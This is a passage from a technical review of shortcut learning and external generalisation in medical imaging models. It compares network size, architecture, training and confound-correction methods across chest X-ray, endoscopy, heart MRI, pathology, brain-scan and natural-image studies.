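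Deeper networks generally had higher AUCs, but the differences were small compared with the effect of batch size, a routine training setting that determines how many images a network processes before each update of its parameters. Raising the batch size from 16 to 32 increased the AUC of the 50-layer ResNet from 0.856 to 0.881. At a batch size of 32, the 152-layer ResNet had an AUC 0.014 higher than the 18-layer one.

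The ranking also depended on the metric. AlexNet had one of the lowest AUCs but the second-highest area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged films that show the finding.

Every test was internal, using films from the same source as the training data. The CheXpert test had only about 200 films. Bressem and colleagues also trained the networks on a COVID-19 collection, where every network had a pooled AUC of at least 0.98, but only 15 of the test films showed COVID-19. The COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues scored just as well on internal tests, then lost about half their above-chance performance on external ones. The sixteen networks could therefore have very different gaps despite their similar internal scores.

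### Three networks for endoscopy

An endoscopy study by Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, includes both an external test and a direct test of a shortcut. The task was to sort images of the digestive tract into eight classes, such as polyps, ulcerative colitis and a normal stomach exit. The three networks differed widely in size:

- MobileViT-S, a network for low-power devices with roughly 5 million parameters
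- ResNet50, a convolutional network with roughly 24 million
- ViT-B/16, a transformer with roughly 86 million, which divides an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other

In cross-validation, ResNet50 had an accuracy of 92.1% and ViT-B/16 had 91.7%. On 1,998 images from another collection, the accuracy of all three networks fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, to between 78% and 80%. External accuracy therefore varied little across a seventeenfold range of parameter counts, although the networks also differed in design.

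Some of the images contain an inset from a device that tracks the position of the endoscope. When Asare and colleagues covered the inset, MobileViT-S lost 9.4 points of accuracy, while ResNet50 showed no significant change. MobileViT-S, the smallest of the three networks, therefore relied more on this shortcut than ResNet50, which is about five times its size. Its accuracy on the main test set did not reveal this reliance, since at 95.5% it was the highest of the three.

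Its external accuracy was still close to the others'. The external images may contain similar insets, or the larger networks may rely on cues that nobody tested. The main test set had only 400 images, so the 9.4 points correspond to about 38 images. Asare and colleagues could not separate the images by patient. If images of the same patient appeared in both training and test data, all the internal scores would be too high and the gaps too wide.

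### Wider networks for heart scans

The clearest effect of size in these studies comes from heart MRI, where larger networks did better. In *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained networks to outline parts of the heart, including the left ventricle (its main pumping chamber) and the myocardium (its muscle wall). They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

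Chen and colleagues trained the networks on data from 3,975 participants in the UK Biobank health study, all scanned on one machine. They tested the networks on 600 other participants and on two external datasets. ACDC covers 100 patients from a French hospital, 80 of them with heart disease. BSCMR-AS covers 599 patients with a narrowed heart valve, from six British hospitals with nine types of scanner.

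They used two designs, called FCN and U-Net, and trained a narrow and a wide version of each. The wide versions had four times as many filters in every layer and about sixteen times as many parameters. The table averages the scores for the left ventricle and the myocardium, the two structures that experts had outlined in all three datasets:

| Network | Parameters | UK Biobank | ACDC | Gap | BSCMR-AS | Gap |
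|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, narrow | 0.98 million | 0.880 | 0.735 | 0.145 | 0.805 | 0.075 |
| FCN, wide | 15.6 million | 0.905 | 0.825 | 0.080 | 0.820 | 0.085 |
| U-Net, narrow | 0.84 million | 0.875 | 0.765 | 0.110 | 0.790 | 0.085 |
| U-Net, wide | 13.4 million | 0.910 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.855 | 0.055 |

On ACDC, the gap was almost twice as large for the narrow networks as for the wide ones. The pattern was the same for the right ventricle, which is harder to outline, where the narrow U-Net scored 0.67 and the wide one 0.82. On BSCMR-AS, the wide U-Net again had the smaller gap, but the wide FCN had a slightly larger gap than the narrow one. A study using only ACDC could therefore have drawn a much stronger conclusion about width than one using only BSCMR-AS.

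Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to data augmentation. They randomly flipped, rotated, rescaled and cropped the training scans to add variety, and suggest that a network needs more capacity to cope with that variety. Leaving out the rescaling lowered the U-Net's average score on ACDC from 0.81 to 0.71, but hardly changed its score on UK Biobank.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. An earlier version of the narrow FCN, trained on the same people with less augmentation, scored 0.755 on ACDC and 0.91 on UK Biobank. With the new training, the narrow FCN scored slightly lower on both, though it improved on BSCMR-AS. It seems to have gained much less from the added variety than the U-Net did. A proper test would require training narrow and wide versions of one design with and without augmentation, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

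The narrow networks were also slightly less accurate on internal data, which may explain part of their larger gap. A U-Net from a shorter training run scored 0.885 on UK Biobank, close to the narrow U-Net's 0.875, but it scored 0.81 on ACDC, compared with 0.765 for the narrow one. If this U-Net was the wide version, as seems likely, about half of the ACDC difference between the wide and narrow networks remains when their internal accuracy is similar.

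There is little sign that shortcuts caused these gaps. The wide U-Net performed about equally well across scanner manufacturers and magnetic field strengths. It had more trouble with unfamiliar anatomy. Most UK Biobank participants were healthy, and the network's score for the myocardium was 0.83 in ACDC patients without heart disease but 0.74 in those with an abnormal right ventricle. The extra width probably helped the network recognise core features in a wider range of hearts.

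The amount of training data may also matter. Chen and colleagues cite Khened and colleagues, who argued that networks with many parameters overfit when data are limited, and whose lightweight network outperformed a U-Net.

### Unused capacity in infrared pathology

Training can also leave a network's capacity almost unused. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained a 50-layer ResNet to find prostate tumours in infrared images of tissue. Each pixel records how strongly the tissue absorbs ten infrared wavelengths, which reveals its chemistry. For comparison, they stained the same tissue with the usual pathology dyes, photographed it and trained the same type of network on the photographs.

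The infrared network was right on 87.6% of its training images and 76.4% of images from new patients. For stained tissue, the figures were 90.1% and 83.9%. (These gaps are between training and test data, and all the patients came from one clinic, so this was not an external test.)

Oh and colleagues then blurred each image until only its average colour or spectrum remained, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained tissue but by less than 0.5 points on infrared images. The infrared networks trained with and without spatial detail made the same prediction for 84% of images. A much simpler classifier that used only the average spectrum would probably have done about as well as the 50-layer network.

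The network learned something from the spatial detail, since it fitted the training images about 5 points better with that detail than without it, but none of the improvement carried over to new patients. Deleting parameters or resetting whole layers damaged the infrared network less than the one for stained tissue. In the experiments on learning rates, networks that were easy to compress were often more robust, but here the network that used less of its capacity generalised worse.

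Oh and colleagues blame simplicity bias. The average spectrum alone classified 82.6% of the training images correctly, which left little loss to make the network learn tissue structure. The spectrum reflects real chemistry and works fairly well on new patients, so it is not strictly a shortcut, but relying on it keeps the network from learning other core features. For example, a small tumour barely changes an image's average spectrum, and the infrared network often missed small tumours.

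The missing information was available. When a separate network converted the infrared images into imitation photographs of stained tissue, a classifier trained on those reached 83.2%. Changing the architecture did much less:

| Network trained on infrared images | Accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.4% |
| Swin v2 (transformer) | 77.3% |
| MLP-Mixer (neither convolutions nor attention) | 78.3% |
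| ConvNeXt (newer convolutional network) | 78.9% |

Each figure has a margin of error of at least 5 points, because the study had only 14 patients. Oh and colleagues chose versions with a capacity similar to ResNet50's, so the comparison tests the networks' design rather than their size. The best result, 84.7%, came from a classifier that combined the infrared images with the imitation photographs.

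The outcome may depend on the task. Oh and colleagues describe a study by O'Leary and colleagues in which spatial context did improve infrared classification of prostate tissue. That study labelled individual pixels instead of whole images, which gives a network far more examples that it cannot classify from the spectrum alone.

### Networks of one design that rely on different cues

Several influential studies of medical shortcuts used a single architecture. They provide little evidence about the effect of capacity, but they show how far reliance on a shortcut can vary when capacity is fixed.

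Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, covered the parts of an image that a doctor would need. They used DenseNet-121 throughout and trained only its last block and classification layer. A network trained on whole chest X-rays recognised effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when a mask hid the lungs, but 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. Some of the 0.86 may come from the effusion itself, since the fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and a tight mask could leave signs of it visible.

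Pneumonia is harder to explain this way. Networks trained and tested on films with a rectangle over the lungs still recognised it with an AUC of at least 0.74. A radiology resident who looked at films without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present.

For glaucoma, the same method missed a likely shortcut. Networks trained and tested on eye photographs without the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, had AUCs near chance (0.44 to 0.58). But for a network trained on the disc alone, slightly enlarging the visible area in the glaucoma photographs raised the AUC to 1.0. The network was apparently using the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself.

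All the chest X-ray networks did worse on films from another collection. For effusion, the AUC was 0.72 after training on whole films and 0.58 after training with the rectangle over the lungs. But the external films were unmasked, so the networks trained on masked films were tested on an unfamiliar type of image as well as a new hospital. Sourget and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one architecture.

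Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray networks, all with the same architecture, DenseNet-121. The networks differed in the diagnosis, the demographic attribute under study, the training method, the settings and the random seed.

Yang and colleagues measured how well each network's features predicted a patient's age, sex or race, and how much its error rates differed between groups. The two were often closely correlated, with a correlation of 0.82 for age, for example, among networks trained to recognise films without disease. Training methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts could reduce the differences in error rates on internal data with little loss of accuracy.

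These improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a higher internal AUC generally had a higher external AUC, but in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer internally tended to be less fair externally. Picking the network whose features contained the least demographic information led to fairer results at new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest internal difference in error rates.

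### How much the training method can change

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways of preventing shortcut learning. For the medical images, they used the same network throughout, an 18-layer ResNet with random starting weights. One task was to recognise effusion on chest X-rays, where the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images. Another was to recognise drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, where an artificial noise filter matched the diagnosis equally often.

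Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of diagnosis and confound during training. Disentanglement divides the network's features into one part for the disease and another for the confound, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Adversarial training penalises features from which a second classifier can predict the confound. The table gives the AUC for three test sets:

| Training method | Effusion, sex unrelated | Effusion, correlation reversed | Drusen, correlation reversed |
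|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and disentanglement | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

For effusion, rebalancing provided nearly all the benefit. Disentanglement added little to the AUC, but it made the disease features less predictive of a patient's sex. A simple classifier could predict sex from those features with 85% accuracy after ERM, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing and disentanglement together. One version of disentanglement, based on an estimate of mutual information, matched the combined method on effusion without rebalancing.

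The success of rebalancing does not necessarily contradict the theory of Sagawa and colleagues. A network of this size could probably memorise the rare films, but Müller and Berens kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which may have come from before it memorised them. They did not vary network size, so the experiment cannot show whether rebalancing would work less well in a larger network.

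### Large pretrained pathology models

The largest networks in medical imaging are foundation models, which learn general features from huge collections of mostly unlabelled images. Researchers then train small classifiers on those features. In pathology, the collections include slides from many laboratories, scanners and staining methods. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that this variety should make the features less sensitive to such differences than features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but it also cites a clinical benchmark in which performance still varied noticeably between sites.

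The features still identify the hospital. De Jong and colleagues, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), looked at the 50 slide images whose features were most similar to those of a given image. Their robustness index is above 1 if these neighbours share the image's cancer type more often than its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1.

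*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports further results from the same work. For nine of the ten models, a classifier could identify the hospital from the model's features with 93% to 99% accuracy. De Jong and colleagues also traced the models' mistakes in recognising cancer to similar images from the same hospital. This pattern of mistakes is better evidence of a shortcut than the presence of hospital information in the features alone.

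A later comparison of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, also described in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found that none was fully robust. Robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.69). This is not an effect of network size, though the two are hard to separate if developers train larger networks on more slides. Standardising stain colours and adjusting features for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the loss of performance.

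More varied data may not always help, either. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* found that foundation models such as Phikon-v2 often encoded which hospital had supplied the tissue. Models trained on a single, carefully selected dataset did so less, although the foundation models were often still better at other tasks.

The most direct evidence on size comes from H0-mini, a small pathology model that was more robust to changes in staining and scanner than larger models, according to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025). But H0-mini is a distilled model, trained to reproduce the output of a larger network, so its robustness may come from this training and not from its size.

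Researchers have had some success reducing the hospital signal without changing the network. *Biased data, biased AI* describes an experiment that trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, to judge which images were similar but never let it match images from the same hospital. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 73% to 41% for lung tissue and from 68% to 43% for brain tissue.

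*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten foundation models, including H0-mini, and measures their robustness on PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres. Fine-tuning small and large models in the same way could help separate the effect of size from that of training, but only if their pretraining data were also comparable.

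## Brain scans: linear models against deep networks

Brain scans are easier to align than chest X-rays. Software can warp each MRI scan to a standard template, so that a given voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) shows roughly the same spot in every brain. It can also reduce each scan to measurements of brain regions. Linear models do well on such data, so brain imaging is useful for comparing them with deep networks.

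The main confounds are also well known. Scans from different scanners vary in brightness, contrast and noise, and researchers usually know which site each scan came from. In *Image encoded biological and non biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, deep networks identified the site of scans from healthy people and people with Parkinson's disease with 85% accuracy. They did equally well after the researchers harmonised the brightness of the scans. Accuracy was only 54% when the networks were given just a map of how each brain had been stretched or squeezed to fit the template.

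### Accuracy within UK Biobank

*Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) tests three linear classifiers, three kernel models and several deep networks. A kernel model compares examples using a fixed similarity function, which lets it draw curved boundaries between classes. Schulz and colleagues trained the models on brain scans from 100 to 8,000 people in the UK Biobank health study to sort people into ten groups by age and sex. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on pictures of the ten handwritten digits.

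| Data | Model | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 8,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 71.6% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Digits | Kernel model | 72.6% | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Brain regions | Logistic regression | 26.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Brain regions | Kernel model | 24.9% | 32.1% | 37.4% |

On the digits, the linear model levelled off while the kernel model pulled ahead. On the brain data, both gained 5 to 7 points at each step, with no sign of levelling off.

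Deep networks followed the same pattern. With 8,000 training examples, a convolutional network reached 98.6% accuracy on the digits. On single slices through the middle of the brain, it reached 34.7% to 36.5%, depending on slice direction, while logistic regression reached 36.1% to 37.6%. Schulz and colleagues also tried a three-dimensional network that had won a brain-imaging competition in 2019. It classified people's sex with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a linear model on 1,024 summary features of the scan. The two models predicted age equally well.

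Noise is one possible explanation. As Schulz and colleagues added more random noise to a compressed version of the digits, the kernel models lost their advantage, and at the highest noise level the learning curves resembled those for brains. Noise can blur a curved boundary between two classes until a straight one does just as well. If this happens in the brain scans, they may contain nonlinear patterns that 8,000 examples are too few to reveal.

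All these figures measure internal accuracy, since the training and test scans both came from UK Biobank. They suggest that a linear model is nearly as accurate as a deep network on familiar data, but they don't show how well either would do on scans from a new scanner.

### Brain age on a new scanner

A brain-age model estimates a person's age from a scan, and researchers use the difference from the person's real age as a possible sign of disease. In *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* (2022), Jirsaraie, Kaufmann and colleagues tested two published models on young people aged 8 to 22. One was a convolutional network, trained on 11,729 lightly processed scans, that estimated age from each of 80 slices and took the median. The other, trained on 35,474 scans, used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of the ones before. Its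 inputs were 1,118 measurements of the thickness, area and volume of brain regions.

The external scans came from two studies. The first had used a Siemens Trio scanner for its early waves and a newer model, the Prisma, for its later ones. The second had used the Prisma throughout, with different settings. Jirsaraie and colleagues also retrained both models, first on young people only (mostly scanned on a Trio) and then with added Prisma scans from the second study. The table gives the average error in years:

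| Model | Training scans | Trio (mean age 11.6) | Prisma, first study (17.4) | Prisma, second study (13.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | All ages | 4.0 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Trees | All ages | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Network | Young people | 1.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Trees | Young people | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Network | Young people, more Prisma scans | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Trees | Young people, more Prisma scans | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

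The original network estimated the age of teenagers scanned on the Prisma at about 40. In the first study, the change of scanner coincided with a rise in participants' age, but that rise probably explains only a small part of the error. On the Trio, the network's estimates followed the line 1.43 × age − 1.2. Extended to age 17.4, that line gives an estimate of 23.7, which is about 6 years too high, whereas the actual error on the Prisma was about 23 years. The Prisma images were also about three times as bright on average, which may have contributed to the error because the network used lightly processed scans.

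The trees coped much better on this measure, but the original network's estimates correlated more strongly with real age in all three samples (0.58 against 0.33 on the Trio, and 0.40 against 0.29 and 0.78 against 0.70 in the two Prisma samples). Most of the network's error was a shift that affected everyone, much like the risk scores that come out too high at a new hospital without changing the AUC. A clinic could correct such a shift with a modest number of its own scans if it knew about it.

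The small errors in the last two rows also need careful interpretation. Ages in the first study's Prisma sample varied so little that predicting 17.4 for everyone would give an average error of about 1.2 years, as good as the best model. The second study is a better test because its ages varied more. In that study, the extra Prisma scans cut the network's error from 4.7 to 1.8 years and the trees' error from 3.4 to 1.9.

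Boosted trees are flexible nonlinear models, so their smaller errors should not be credited to lower capacity. Jirsaraie and colleagues point out that the two models also differed in training data, image processing and input features. The software that measures brain regions may have removed much of the scanner's influence before the data reached the trees.

### Linear models with few and many inputs

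Baecker, Dafflon and colleagues (2021) come closer to isolating the effect of capacity in *Brain age prediction*, because all their models are linear and use the same people's scans. They trained the models on scans of 10,480 people from one UK Biobank site and tested them on scans of 344 from another. The inputs were the volumes of 101 brain regions, every voxel in the brain, or 150 principal components (the combinations of voxels that vary most between people).

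The results below are for support vector regression, a form of linear regression that ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance:

| Inputs | Average error, first site | Average error, second site |
|---|---|---|
| 101 regions | 4.43 years | 4.06 years |
| 150 principal components | 3.89 years | 3.77 years |
| All voxels | 4.33 years | 4.69 years |

Only the model with a weight for every voxel did worse at the second site. It had far more weights than training examples, and in a separate analysis its training error was close to zero at every sample size. With 344 people, each error at the second site is uncertain by about 0.2 years, so the individual changes could be due to chance. But all three models were tested on the same people, so it is harder to attribute to chance that one got worse while the other two improved.

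Other linear methods gave nearly the same results on the regions and components. One of them, relevance vector regression, kept its accuracy at the second site even with all the voxels (3.69 and 3.66 years), although 41 of its 100 training runs underfitted the data. Having many inputs therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy at a new site. The shift was also mild, since both sites used the same scanner model and protocol.

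### A convolutional network for preterm infants

In a study of very preterm infants, the deep network did better than the linear model on a second scanner. Li, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Objective and Automated Detection of Diffuse White Matter Abnormality in Preterm Infants*, trained classifiers to find unusually bright areas in the brain's white matter. Each classifier looked at a small square of the scan and decided whether the voxel at its centre was abnormal. The training data came from 50 infants scanned on a Siemens machine. Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on 45 other infants from the same group and on 28 from an earlier study that had used a GE machine. The table gives the Dice coefficient, the measure of overlap used in the heart study:

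| Classifier | Siemens | GE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.859 | 0.845 | 0.014 |
| Fully connected network | 0.817 | 0.788 | 0.029 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.806 | 0.786 | 0.020 |

The convolutional network significantly outperformed the support vector machine on the GE scans. If anything, the comparison favored the support vector machine, because Li and colleagues chose its main setting by its performance on the test data. The study had too few infants to measure the gaps precisely enough to rank them.

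The fully connected network was also nonlinear, but it scored almost the same as the linear model on the GE scans. The convolutional network's advantage therefore seems to come from its design, which suits images, rather than from flexibility alone. It also had only 6,264 parameters, while the training data contained about five million squares.

This was a fairly easy test of how models handle a change of scanner. Li and colleagues first put every scan on a common brightness scale. The experts who labelled the scans started with all white matter more than 1.4 standard deviations brighter than the brain's average, then corrected the result by hand. The labels were therefore close to a brightness threshold that applied equally to both machines.

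### What linear correction leaves behind

Many researchers try to remove the influence of scanner or site before training a model. The standard method is confound regression, which predicts each feature from the confound with a linear model and keeps only the remainder. When the confound is the site, this amounts to subtracting each site's average.

Suppose a brain measurement has nothing to do with a disease, but two scanners record it differently. Half the scans come from each site, and the two values at each site are equally common:

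| Site | Share with the disease | Recorded values | Average | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9 or 11 | 10 | −1 or +1 |
| B | 90% | 16 or 24 | 20 | −4 or +4 |

Before correction, any model can distinguish the sites and reach 90% accuracy by classifying everyone at site B as sick. After correction, the feature's average is zero for both sick and healthy people, so logistic regression gives it no weight and has an AUC of 0.5. But the spread still differs between sites. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of the corrected feature, classify everyone above 2 as sick, and reach 90% accuracy again. At a new hospital with a scanner like site B's, where 10% of people have the disease, the same network would be 10% accurate.

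Rescaling each site's values to the same spread would solve the problem in this example, but other traces of the site could remain. For instance, two measurements might rise together at one site and move in opposite directions at the other. Each measurement alone would look the same at both sites, and only a model that combines them nonlinearly, as in the XOR problem, could identify the site from the pair.

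In *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020) show with real and simulated data that correcting each input in this way can produce false positives, because models learn confound information that the regression cannot remove. They propose correcting the predictions instead, by separating the performance the confounds can explain from the rest. In the example above, the network's predictions add nothing once the site is known, so this test would attribute its whole 90% to the site. The method shows how much of a model's performance to trust, but the model still relies on the shortcut.

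### When the correction adds information

Confound regression can also put information into features that had none. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, explain how this happens with a feature that is either 0 or 1. If its average is 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other, subtracting each group's average leaves −0.50 or 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 or 0.48 in the second. The feature was almost useless before, but now each value belongs to only one group, so a decision tree can separate the groups with three thresholds.

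Hamdan and colleagues tested the most extreme case by using the label itself as the confound. If the correction worked, every model should then do worse. Logistic regression did, but decision trees improved on 8 of 10 standard datasets, random forests (collections of trees) and small neural networks on 7 each, and a kernel model on 5. In one example, a tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 although the corrected features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. The researchers then shuffled each feature between people, which destroyed any real link to the label. The AUC was 0.48 without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the correction must have supplied the information.

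Weaker confounds can leak as well. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise ADHD from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. Its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. Correcting for depression alone raised it to 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they shuffled the speech features first. A classifier like this might seem ready for clinical use even though its predictions partly reflect depression. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports a similar but smaller improvement in predictions from speech data after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to leakage.

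A small model can exploit a leak. In a test on heart-disease data, a decision tree had 117 nodes and an AUC of 0.74 before the correction, but only 5 nodes and an AUC of 0.99 after it. The important change is from a linear model to a nonlinear one, as with the networks on constructed data. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in their linear models, but they don't rule it out.

Continuous features can leak as well as those with only a few possible values. The speech features were all continuous, and Hamdan and colleagues attribute their leakage to non-normal distributions. Skewed features also leaked in simulations, and the effect grew with the number of features, which is often large in brain imaging. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* (More et al., 2020) tested four ways of removing confounds when predicting sex from brain scans, and found mixed results when the test data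 came from a different dataset with a different pattern of confounding.

### Training a network to ignore a confound

Confound regression needs a fixed list of features, whereas a deep network learns its own during training. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) therefore uses adversarial training, as Müller and Berens did for X-rays and eye scans. A second network is trained to predict the confound from the learned features. Because this network is nonlinear, the method can penalise traces of the confound that a linear regression would miss.

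Zhao and colleagues' version also tries to preserve real links between the confound and the disease. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise HIV infection from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were older on average, but HIV may also speed up brain ageing, so removing everything related to age could remove signs of the disease. They therefore trained the second network only on healthy people, so that the main network would ignore normal ageing.

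| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, groups matched by age | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger patients correctly identified | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Correlation between real age and age predicted from the features | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The ordinary network missed most of the younger patients, as one would expect if it used signs of ageing as a shortcut. The main network's architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the training method.

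How well the method works depends on which group the second network learns from. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted the sex of adolescents from brain scans, with stage of puberty as the confound. On boys and girls matched for puberty, the ordinary network had a balanced accuracy of 87.3%. Adversarial training raised this to 88.5% when the second network learned from boys, but lowered it to 84.3% with girls and 83.3% with both. The confounds in these experiments were age and puberty, and all the tests used held-out people from the same studies, so the results do not show how well the method would remove the influence of a scanner.

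## Natural images: comparisons across many models

Thousands of image classifiers are publicly available, from small networks to very large ones. Some researchers test hundreds of them and plot each model's external accuracy against its internal accuracy. If the points form a line, internal accuracy predicts external accuracy. If large models relied more on shortcuts that fail on the new data, they would fall below the line that smaller models follow.

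### Size and architecture along one line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most conditions were artificial changes such as blur and noise, but four were test sets of new photographs or video frames. For the standard models, a linear fit to ImageNet accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy (*r*² = 1.00 after rounding) on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure. The fit was almost as good on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and poses (0.95), and on one set of video frames (0.95), but looser on the other (0.83). The standard models ranged from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and no architecture was much more robust than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

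Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
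| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, the collection included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests and support vector machines, working directly on pixels. These simple classifiers fell on the same line as the deep networks, at its less accurate end. Miller and colleagues also varied the size, regularisation and optimiser within each family of models, and the results stayed on the line (*R*² = 0.99). Training for less time or on as little as 1% of the data also moved models along the line.

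In these large collections, size varies along with other factors, because the biggest networks are often the newest and have the most refined training recipes. This is less of a problem for a negative result than for a positive one. If hundreds of models with different sizes and recipes all lie on one line, size could have its own effect only if something else cancelled it out. For CIFAR-10, the experiments within each family make such cancellation unlikely. A group of large models above the line would be harder to interpret, because any factor that varied with size could be the cause.

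### A line does not rule out shortcuts

Miller and colleagues give a simple model that produces such a line. The inputs of the two classes are centred at *μ* and −*μ*, with standard deviation *σ* in every direction. In the new data, the centres are *α* times as far from zero and the spread is *γ* times as large. The centres also move a distance *β* in opposite directions along a line Δ. For a linear classifier with weights *θ*,

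internal accuracy = Φ(*m*)

external accuracy = Φ( (*α*/*γ*) · *m* + (*β*/(*γσ*)) · cos(*θ*, Δ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *m* measures how well the weights separate the training classes. If Δ is a random direction among many inputs, its cosine with any fixed set of weights is close to zero. The second term then disappears, and all linear classifiers lie on one line once the accuracies are converted with the inverse of Φ. With *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1, for instance, an internal accuracy of 90% always goes with an external accuracy of about 82%.

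A shortcut breaks the assumption that Δ is random, because training has put weight on the feature that changes. If *β* = 0.5, *σ* = 1 and the cosine is −0.8, the same 90% classifier is only 69% accurate on the new data. But if every model relied on the shortcut equally, the second term would be the same for all of them, and they would again fall on a line, below the original one.

Different networks appear to share weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed the class's usual spurious cues, then compared 89 models' accuracy on the top- and bottom-ranked images. Some classes had much larger accuracy gaps than others, and these gaps were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models.

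Test sets can also create differences between models. ImageNet-A consists of images that one 50-layer ResNet misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than this network on ImageNet performed near chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against model size could therefore show a sudden benefit of scale that comes mostly from how the researchers chose the images.

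### When higher internal accuracy goes with lower external accuracy

The relationship between internal and external accuracy did not hold on Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals and the external ones from a fourth. Among models with about 95% internal accuracy, Miller and colleagues found external accuracies from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

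Teney and colleagues looked more closely at Camelyon17, using the ten differently seeded copies of a DenseNet-121 mentioned earlier. They froze all but the last layer of each copy and retrained that layer with ten further seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every copy, the classifiers with higher internal accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy, meaning accuracy at another hospital. The range was narrow. In one enlarged plot, internal accuracy runs from about 96% to 98% and external accuracy from about 80% to 82%. The trend became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another, some of which had lower internal accuracy but higher external accuracy.

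The usual way of choosing models can hide such a trend. Suppose two networks have these accuracies:

| | Internal / external, early in training | Internal / external, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 94% / 80% | 97% / 74% |
| Network B | 93% / 68% | 97% / 62% |

A researcher who keeps only the version with the best internal score sees only the last column, where internal accuracy is the same and external accuracy varies for no visible reason. Within each network, though, external accuracy falls six points as internal accuracy rises by its last few points. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the classifiers trained for ten passes, from all ten copies, the points formed this pattern, a vertical strip.

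They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets: Waterbirds, online comments, summaries of scientific papers and, to a small extent, yearbook portraits. On the fifth, a set of hospital readmission records, internal and external performance mostly rose together. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, and prove a lower bound on external error for linear classifiers.

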